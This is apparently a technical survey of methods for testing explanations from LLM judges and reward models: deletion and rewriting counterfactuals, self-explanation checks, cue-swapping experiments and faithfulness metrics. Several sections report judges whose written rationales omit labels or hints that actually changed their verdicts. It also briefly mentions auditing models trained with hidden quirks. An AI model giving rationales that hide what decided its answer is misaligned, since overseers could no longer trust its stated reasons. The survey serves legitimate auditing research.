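Some errors are too large for cancellation to make sense. Reber and colleagues found that when a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer questions. Their examples still include a response that asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Told to make it positive, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of the Task Rabbit service, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite was a more negative explanation of the same service and scored 0.094. RATE compares these two explanations, so it measures the effect of sentiment on GPT-4o's explanation rather than on the original question.

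An attribute can also make no sense for a particular text. For example, one response asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size, which had no obvious sentiment. After two rewrites, it asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". The researchers read samples of the rewrites to catch such cases and avoided data sets where the attribute was often undefined, but they concede that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

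The instruction for the second rewrite also has to reverse the first rewrite. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues used opposite instructions, "make it longer" and "make it shorter", each with a request to change nothing else. For vagueness, they asked first for a broad overview and then for more depth on the most relevant point, so the two versions differ in the topics they cover as well as in vagueness. Reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, and some of that preference may be for broad coverage.

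### Choosing between deletion and rewriting

| | Deletion | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| What it can test | Text that is already there | Any attribute that an instruction can describe, including missing content |
| Locality | Identifies exact words and leaves the rest unchanged | Changes many words, often including some unrelated to the attribute |
| Fluency | Often leaves broken sentences | Usually fluent |
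| Smallest change | An investigator can check that no smaller set of deletions works | No practical way to show that a smaller rewrite would not work |
| Cost | Hundreds or thousands of scorer runs | Few scorer runs, plus the cost of the rewrites |
| Reliance on a second model | None for plain deletion | Depends on how the rewriter understands the attribute, and on its style and errors |

Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or about a quarter of a cent per review. When the scorer is an expensive LLM judge, rewriting may cost less than deletion. If each text is scored ten times, SEDC takes at least 2,970 judge runs to find a three-word deletion set in a 100-word response. Scoring the 30 versions that Jiang and colleagues generate takes 300 judge runs, plus 32 calls to the rewriter. Adding ten neutral paraphrases for each response would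 bring the total to 500 judge runs.

The two approaches also work well in sequence. Rewriting can suggest an explanation, and a smaller edit can then test it. Jiang and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o rewrote responses to be less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?" They collected 110 pairs of replies that differ by little more than those two words, so neither length nor GPT-4o's general style can explain much of the difference in score. Pythia scored the rude version higher in 75% of pairs, v2 in 56% and v1 in 51%. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024, did so in 30% and 15%.

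## Comparing the judge's own explanation with its behaviour

An investigator can also ask an LLM judge why response A won, or what smallest edit to A would make B win. Either question takes a single call, and neither works with a reward model that outputs only a number. But the judge's answer is generated text and may be wrong, so it needs testing. Most tests of such answers use simpler tasks, such as classifying film reviews, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

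### Checking the answer in a fresh context

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates the test with a model that screens job applicants. Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a senior software post. The user asks it to change at most five words of the CV so that it would say yes, and it replaces the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. The user then submits the edited CV with the original question in a new session. The model says yes, so changing the degree was enough to change the decision.

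The edited text has to be judged in a new session because the old one contains the first verdict, the request to reverse it and the edit. In the old session, the model might reverse its verdict because the conversation led up to that, whatever the effect of the edit. With a judge, the new session should keep the original instructions, rival response and order of responses. If the judge's verdicts vary between runs, the edited text should be judged several times, like any other text.

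Madsen and colleagues apply the same idea to three kinds of answer:

| What the model provides | What goes into the new session | The answer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| An edited text | The edited text | The model gives the opposite answer |
| A list of the words that mattered | The original text with those words blanked out | The model answers "unknown" |
| A copy of the text with the important words blanked out | That copy | The model answers "unknown" |

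The edit must aim for the opposite of the model's own decision. If a model wrongly classifies a positive review as negative, and the investigator goes by the correct label and asks for an edit that makes it negative, the unchanged review would pass because the model already classifies it that way. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by discarding the texts that the model gets wrong. With a judge, the investigator can ask for the reverse of its own verdict, so no correct answer is needed.

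On film reviews, the edits passed most often for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral 7B, and the blanked-out copies for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits worked only on film reviews, while its word lists worked only on two of the other tasks. These models date from 2023, but the results show that success with one kind of answer or task is weak evidence of success with another.

Madsen and colleagues use "faithful" for an answer that passes the check. "Valid" is the better word, because an answer that replaced the whole text would also pass. A failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a different wording of the request might have produced an edit that works. But most users ask only once, so Madsen and colleagues consider it a serious problem if even one wording fails.

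### Valid edits are rarely minimal

To check whether an edit is the smallest that changes a model's prediction, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tabular prediction tasks put into words. The models had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task has fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for every one and find the nearest input with the opposite prediction.

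They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. If $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the model's edit and $z_M$ the nearest input that changes the prediction, the excess distance is

$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

Suppose the income prediction for a 40-year-old would change if the person were 44 with the same education. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the smallest edit has a distance of (4/79)/2, or about 0.025. If the model proposes age 56 instead, the distance is 0.101 and the excess is 0.076.

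The seven models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each first received a plain request for a counterfactual and then, separately, a request for the smallest possible edit, with an explanation of how distance was measured. The table shows o3's results. Excess distance is averaged over valid edits, and an exact answer is a valid edit for which no other valid edit has a smaller distance.

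| Task | Excess distance, plain request | Exact answers, plain request | Excess distance, minimal request | Exact answers, minimal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

With the plain request, all of o3's edits were valid, but they went much further than necessary. To make a house expensive, it set the size and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to their maximum values in 46% of cases. Such an edit shows that large houses cost more, but not what the model's prediction for this house depended on. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of answers were exact.

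The minimal request caused the opposite problem. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%, because most edits were now too small to change the prediction. The average share of exact answers rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The small excess distances in the table make the results look better than they are, because they leave out the invalid edits. A small edit changes the prediction only if the original was already close to the boundary, so those averages come mainly from the easy cases.

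These failures probably occur because models don't work out what they themselves would predict. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the traces often treated the classifier as some other system. Instructing a model to predict its own answer step by step raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate session. An unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures of Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, because 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Arithmetic errors don't explain every failure either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four inputs correctly.

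They expect models to do worse on inputs with more features, and a 100-word response can be edited in far more ways than a table with four columns. But a model may be better at identifying which words make a review negative than at locating its own cut-off for house prices.

### Counterfactual edits of ordinary text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on ordinary text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). In one task the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and in the other they decided whether one statement follows from another. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to get the opposite label, and then classified the edited version. The table shows how often the label changed for six of the models.

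| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points, but this averages a steep rise among small models with a much flatter one among larger models. On film reviews, Llama gained only 2.5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, about three doublings. Since most judges are in or above that range, their size is unlikely to help much in predicting how reliable their edits are.

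For the models in the table with at least 7 billion parameters, these success rates are much higher than the 36% average on the income task, although both studies asked for minimal edits. This may be partly because the edits to text were larger than necessary. In one example from the prompts, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Perhaps changing one of the three criticisms would have been enough. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the edit distance on film reviews averaged 22% of the text's length. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked, so the study can show that the edited texts stay fairly close to the originals but not that the edits are minimal.

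The researchers also tried having each model first list the words behind its decision and then change only those. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, this put more of the edits on words people had marked as evidence than the other two prompts did. It also usually kept the text closest to the original. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it made the edits less likely to change the label, but in their figures the edits changed the label more often than the plain prompt's did in 11 of the 20 combinations. They did so less often in the other 9, including all six with the three largest Qwen models. For large models, the explanations that look most sensible to people may therefore change the label somewhat less often.

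### Asking for the most important words

A judge could also name the words that decided its verdict. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether a model does this better after writing a counterfactual, using 100 reviews from each of three collections. In the direct method, the model classified a review and listed its most important words. In the other method, shown below, it first edited the review to reverse the classification, then compared the two versions and listed the words.

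The list was scored by replacing its words in the review with blanks and having the same model fill them in to reverse the review's sentiment. The list succeeded if the model then classified the new review differently from the original.

| Reviews (average length) | Words named | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, after a counterfactual | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, after a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
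| Amazon products (11 words) | 1 | 82% | 82% | 69% | 69% |
| Film sentences (18 words) | 1 | 70% | 71% | 62% | 69% |
| Full film reviews (213 words) | 5 | 72% | 75% | 68% | 70% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can help, but most of the gains are small relative to the sampling error. With samples of 100 reviews, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

A larger difficulty is that the score depends on what the model can write in the blanks. If the model blanks out "twice" in "I watched this film twice" and fills the gap with "and hated it", the review becomes negative, but that doesn't show that "twice" had made it positive. Blanking out and refilling randomly chosen words would show how often this happens, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Deleting the named words and scoring the text again is a more direct test, because it adds no new words.

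### Swapping a cue

The checks so far start from the judge's explanation and test whether it works. Another approach is to plant a cue that ought not to matter, confirm that it changes the verdict, and see whether the judge's rationale mentions it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt included a sentence about each one, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and an equivalent sentence dating the other response to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and left everything else the same.

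GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. An answer attributed to an expert gained 18 points over one attributed to an unknown source, and the rate at which Gemini chose the first story changed by 22 points when the labels "human" and "LLM" were swapped. None of the rationales mentioned a label, and the reasons given were qualities of the winning text, such as clarity or completeness.

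The researchers call the difference between the two selection rates the verdict shift rate. They define it as the share of verdicts that change, but what they calculate is a net figure. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text under both labellings, $c$ the share in which it follows the favoured label, and $d$ the share in which it goes against that label. Then

$$\text{VSR} = (a+c)-(a+d) = c-d$$

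while the share of verdicts that change is $c+d$. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points therefore means that at least 30% of the verdicts changed, and possibly many more. A shift of zero could mean that the label had no effect, or that it changed equally many verdicts in each direction.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Its cue acknowledgment rate is the share of all rationales that refer to the label. The table shows two kinds of label on LitBench.

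| Judge | Date: verdict shift | Date: mentioned | Education: verdict shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. But Qwen3's 74-point shift means that at least 74 of 100 pairs got different verdicts, and those pairs have 148 rationales. Only 26 of its 200 rationales mentioned education, so even if all 26 belonged to affected pairs, at least 122 of the 148 didn't mention a label that had changed the outcome.

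The same calculation gives weaker evidence against the rationales on ELI5. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's rationales and the shift was 37 points, so it could have appeared in every affected rationale. Averaged over all labels and judges, mentions were more common on ELI5 than on LitBench (10% versus 2%), although the labels had somewhat less effect (18 points versus 23).

Rationales can also mention cues that have little net effect on verdicts, so a mention does not prove that the cue affected the verdict. On ELI5, Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of rationales, but its net shift was only 3 points. Gender labels had little net effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

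The design limits what can be concluded in three ways. The prompts asked for only a brief reason, and on ELI5 they directed the judge to correctness and clarity, which made it less likely to mention the label. Neither paper reports verdicts without labels, so an apparent preference for "2025" could instead be a penalty for "1950". A judge might also reasonably use some of these labels, since a 1950 answer to a scientific question may well be out of date. The verdict may then be defensible, but the judge's rationale still omits something that decided it.

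### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at the explanations themselves. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases written by the same language model, so neither was really better. The prompt labelled one as written by an LLM and the other by an older summarising program. These labels could be correct, swapped, absent or replaced by an impressive-looking but uninformative badge.

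The researchers compared explanations in cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). This is hard to believe, because by their formula 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be much more alike than that. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. They also randomised the order of the summaries on each trial, which alone could change the wording of the explanations.

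In another test, the judge first saw swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. It revised its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judge had to collect quotations for each criterion first and then base its scores and verdict on those notes alone. The ordinary judges almost never declared a tie, whereas the judges using notes did so for 82% to 94% of pairs when they saw no labels. Much of the improvement may therefore come from allowing ties, which are the right answer when two summaries are equivalent. Telling a judge that its information was wrong may also prompt it to change its answer, just as an earlier conversation can when an investigator tests an edit.

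Tapwal and colleagues also tested a different kind of cue by padding one summary with redundant text. The padding moved 4% to 11% of ordinary verdicts towards the longer summary, and 9% to 14% when the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under those criteria, 48% to 70% of the explanations echoed the cue, for example by treating length as detail. The more structured explanations were therefore not more reliable. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between judges may be noise.

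### Does leaving out a cue make a rationale unfaithful?

When a cue changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many researchers wrongly dismiss the rest of the reasoning as well. A short text can't list everything that influences a model, and the reasons it does give may still have affected the answer.

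They tested this on multiple-choice questions, with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some prompts included a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the three small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their reasoning texts did not mention the hint. The researchers then replaced those texts with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

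A second test separated two routes by which the hint could act. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning written for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning written under its influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning passed on part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

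The same test would work on a judge that writes its rationale first. Suppose A normally wins with probability 0.4. If the prompt calls A's author an expert but the old rationale stays, the probability rises to 0.5, so the direct effect is 0.1. If the prompt has no label but the judge receives the rationale written with the label, the probability is 0.7, so the indirect effect is 0.3. The rationale influences the verdict, perhaps because it dwells on A's strengths, but it would still mislead a reader about why those strengths received so much attention.

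This defence doesn't cover the rationales in *The Silent Judge* or *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The output format in those experiments had the judge name its chosen response before giving a reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. For Gemma 3 4B, the probability that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor was close to 0.9, which they take as a sign that a single text is merely incomplete. But if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would give

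$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89$$

Someone who reads one rationale would usually see no mention. For two less conspicuous hints, extra samples made little difference to the small models.

Their argument does rule out the common inference that a stated reason did not matter because the rationale omitted another influence. If a rationale praises A for its clarity but omits an influential label, clarity may still have affected the judgment, and an investigator can test this separately by rewriting A to be less clear. For someone checking a judge for bias, however, the omission is the main problem, because reading the rationales would not have revealed the label's effect.

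### Using the judge's answer to guide a search

A self-explanation can still save a lot of work if the investigator treats it as a suggestion to test. Suppose a judge names six words in a 100-word response. A program can delete each of the 63 nonempty combinations of those words and score each result in a fresh context, which is far fewer tests than the 166,750 needed to try every set of up to three words in the whole response. Any deletion that reverses the verdict is a valid explanation, and the smallest of these is the smallest explanation among those six words. There may still be a smaller one elsewhere in the response.

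An edit that changes more than it needs to is useful for the same purpose, because an investigator can undo parts of it. When o3 changes all four features of a house, there are only 14 ways to undo some but not all of the changes. Testing these shows which features are enough to change the prediction, and the investigator can then reduce each remaining change until the prediction is about to revert. The plain request may therefore be more useful than the minimal one, because a search can start from a valid edit but has little to work on when given an edit too small to change the prediction. The same approach works on a rewritten response if the investigator can separate the rewrite into individual changes.

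The search should also include candidates that the judge didn't name. If a date label decided the verdict, deleting only the words that the judge praises in its rationale might never reveal it. Labels, formatting and the order of the responses are few enough to test every time, and swapping two labels takes one more comparison.

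## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose response A beats response B, but loses once someone deletes its sentence "A 2021 trial found the same." The deletion is a valid explanation of the verdict. An investigator might use it to support any of these claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changed under this edit | A lost without this sentence | A fresh score for the edited text, from several runs if verdicts vary |
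| It changes under other reasonable edits of the same content | A loses whenever it lacks the trial, however someone removes it | Several ways of removing the content, rewordings that keep it, and random deletions for comparison |
| The explanation predicts verdicts on new texts | The judge favours responses that cite a trial | Predictions about new texts, compared with predictions made without the explanation |
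| The explanation describes the model's internal computation | Something inside the judge registers the citation and raises A's chances | Experiments that change the model's internal state |

A valid deletion set establishes only that the verdict changed under this edit.

Researchers use "faithful" for more than one of these claims. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning, and notes that nobody has true explanations to compare one with. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) restricts the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour that experiments on the input can test.

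Such experiments can't establish what happens inside the model, because two models may reach the same verdicts in different ways. One judge might treat a citation as evidence, while another reacts to the digits in "2021". If every citation in the test texts has a year, the two judges will behave alike. An investigator would need access to their internals to compare how they work, for example by replacing part of a judge's internal state during a run and checking whether the verdict changes.

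### Rescoring

Scoring the edited text again shows whether the explanation is valid. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence, because both a model's answers and its explanations can vary between runs. Even a reversal that persists across many runs may come from a side effect of the deletion, such as a shorter response, a broken sentence or out-of-distribution text.

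### Random deletions of the same size

To check for side effects, the investigator can delete other parts of A at random, matching the number of units and their total length, and count how often A loses. If $b$ out of $m$ random deletions reverse the verdict, the usual estimate of the probability that a random deletion does as well as the explanation is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With no reversals in 100 random deletions, this value is about 0.01. A low value means that deleting this much text at random rarely makes A lose, so it matters which words are deleted.

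Comparing an explanation with random deletions is unfair if the random deletions damage the text in a different way. Deleting four scattered words can make four sentences ungrammatical, while deleting a four-word phrase may leave the grammar intact. Random words are also often "the" or "of", so deleting an explanation made up of nouns may easily change the score more. It is better to delete random phrases when the explanation is a phrase, and random nouns when it consists of nouns.

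The random deletions should also avoid the words in the explanation. Otherwise, if the explanation consists of four words from a 100-word response, four words chosen at random have a 15% chance of including at least one of them.

### Other edits of the same content

When Hase and colleagues define their measures of an explanation, they write the replacement into the formula, because the result depends on it as well as on the chosen words. In similar notation, a deletion set $E$ passes this test if

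$$V\big(\text{Replace}_\rho(x,E)\big)\neq V(x)\quad\text{for every reasonable replacement }\rho$$

The test also needs edits that change the words but keep the content. If A still wins after the sentence becomes "Researchers confirmed this in a 2021 trial", but loses when filler replaces the sentence, the citation explains the win better than the wording does.

Karvonen and colleagues give an example with both kinds of edit. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The names "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed the error, while "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, triggered it. These results support the explanation that the error comes from names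 that suggest a range, rather than from the particular words "max" and "min".

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether their edits could be reproduced from a description. They gave an AI agent only the intended change, such as turning an athlete into a musician, and let it make the edit in its own way. About 90% of the results replicated. Deletion sets for close verdicts will probably replicate less often, because the researchers had already removed vague explanations and edits with middling effects.

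Passing a test with two replacements is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if both replacements have the same fault. For example, deleting text and replacing it with underscores both leave a sentence incomplete, so a judge that penalises incomplete sentences could reverse its verdict in either case.

### Putting the content into another text

If a citation helped A, it should help some other responses too. The investigator can add the deleted sentence $u$ to another response $z$ and compare the score with that of $z$ plus a neutral sentence $n$ of the same length:

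$$G=r(x,z+u)-r(x,z+n)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model. If B scores 2.1 with the citation and 1.5 with the neutral sentence, the citation raises B's score by 0.6 points, so its effect is not confined to A.

A small or negative $G$ is harder to interpret. The sentence "A 2021 trial found the same" makes sense only after a claim that the trial supports, and B may not make that claim. B may also already cite a source, in which case another adds little. A large $G$ can also mislead, because the citation may be worth more in B than it was in A if B has no other evidence.

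Karvonen and colleagues describe a test of this kind on code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. An AI model that read the exchange guessed that the surrounding code had caused the error. But Gemma made the same error when the expression appeared alone, so the error did not depend on the surrounding code.

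### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, propose two measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model assigns to its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ now stand for the words in the explanation. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the explanation is removed from the input, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the explanation is kept, so a low value is good.

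A counterfactual explanation can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. Take the response with the four phrases a, b, c and d, which leads its rival by 1.0 points, and use its reward model score in place of the probability:

| Phrases in the explanation | Loss when they are missing | Loss when they are all that remains |
|---|---|---|
| b and d | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| a and c | 1.1 | 1.2 |
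| a and b | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Deleting b and d makes the response lose, but it also loses when only b and d remain. The response still wins without a and b, and it also wins when only those two remain. Testing for sufficiency therefore shows which parts of the response are enough to win, which a deletion set does not show.

If a method ranks words instead of choosing a set, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They include a random ranking for comparison. These are their results for a classifier of film reviews, along with a measure of how well each ranking matched the passages that people had marked as evidence:

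| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Deleting random words gives almost a third of LIME's comprehensiveness, so LIME's 0.187 would be misleading without the bottom row. Attention matched people's choices best, but deleting the words it picked had the least effect of the three methods, which illustrates the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. On long medical articles, with a weaker classifier, LIME barely beat the random ranking, with a comprehensiveness of 0.006 against −0.001.

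Both measures depend on how the model treats text with words removed, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that they can therefore be manipulated. They greatly raised a model's scores on these measures without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. In principle, a developer could do this by having the model detect fragments, then give high confidence to the extracted words and low confidence to the remaining text. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

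### Grading a deletion method by deletion

A search for deletions that change the output will score well on a measure of how much deletions change the output. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for the word ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step. Even a version that kept only one partial solution beat LIME by a decent margin and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these measures has no reason to use another method.

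This can also be a reason to doubt the measures. The search gets high scores by construction, even from deletions that merely confuse the model. The same is true of SEDC and the other searches for deletion sets, since every set they report reverses the verdict. If one method needs four deletions and another needs six, the first is better at finding small sets, but its four words may not better explain what the model responds to. To check, an investigator needs a test that the search did not optimise for, such as one with a different replacement, new texts or a feature with a known effect.

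### Planted features

An investigator can test an explanation method on a case with a known answer by planting a feature that affects the score. For a reward model, a developer might add the phrase "in summary" to most of the preferred responses in the training data. For an LLM judge, a label or hint in the prompt is enough. The investigator first adds and removes the feature to check that it changes verdicts, then sees whether the explanation method finds it. Including a second feature that has no effect, like the vowels in Reber and colleagues' typo experiment, shows whether the method also produces false alarms.

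Passing a test with a planted feature shows that the method can detect an effect of that kind and size. Its explanations of other verdicts may still be unfaithful, because planted features are often unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues note that a training method by Hase and Potts, intended to make models' stated reasoning more faithful, gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

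Auditing games raise the same concern. In these tests, developers train a model to have a hidden quirk, and an auditor tries to discover it. Tools that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) have helped auditors considerably. Karvonen and colleagues think this is partly because the quirk shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary verdict is usually already in the text, so it would not stand out.

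### Predicting answers from explanations

Simulatability is the extent to which someone can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation. In the counterfactual version, a predictor sees the original input and the model's answer to it, then guesses the model's answer to a related input, with and without the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on seven sets of structured records put into words, such as patients who might have heart disease. They took 1,000 pairs of records from each set. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as predictors. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

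$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

Every model's explanations of its own answers helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. But about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. It did swerve when the researchers swapped the genders, even though the numbers were still equal.

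Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. Across model families, NSG ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes did nearly as well, so most of the gain required no special knowledge of the model. An explanation can help by stating an obvious criterion that many models share.

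Results also depend on the predictor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, with seven ways of writing the follow-up question. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker LLM predictor by about 31 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one by about 15. The predictors could decline to answer, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right 40.5% of the time on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

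Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. Explanations raised the accuracy of their predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Hong and Roth's second study, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), tests explanations that quote the input, which are closer to deletion sets. It used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini as the predictor. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

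| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A reason given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

For Llama 3 8B, the most influential sentence brought a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. But the predictor's prompt did not include the passage, so either a quoted sentence or the reasoning could help by supplying facts needed for the second question. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers.

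### CHIVE

These studies choose the questions in advance. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system that Karvonen and colleagues built, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tests what causes it. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in any single answer.
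3. An agent runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Claude rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

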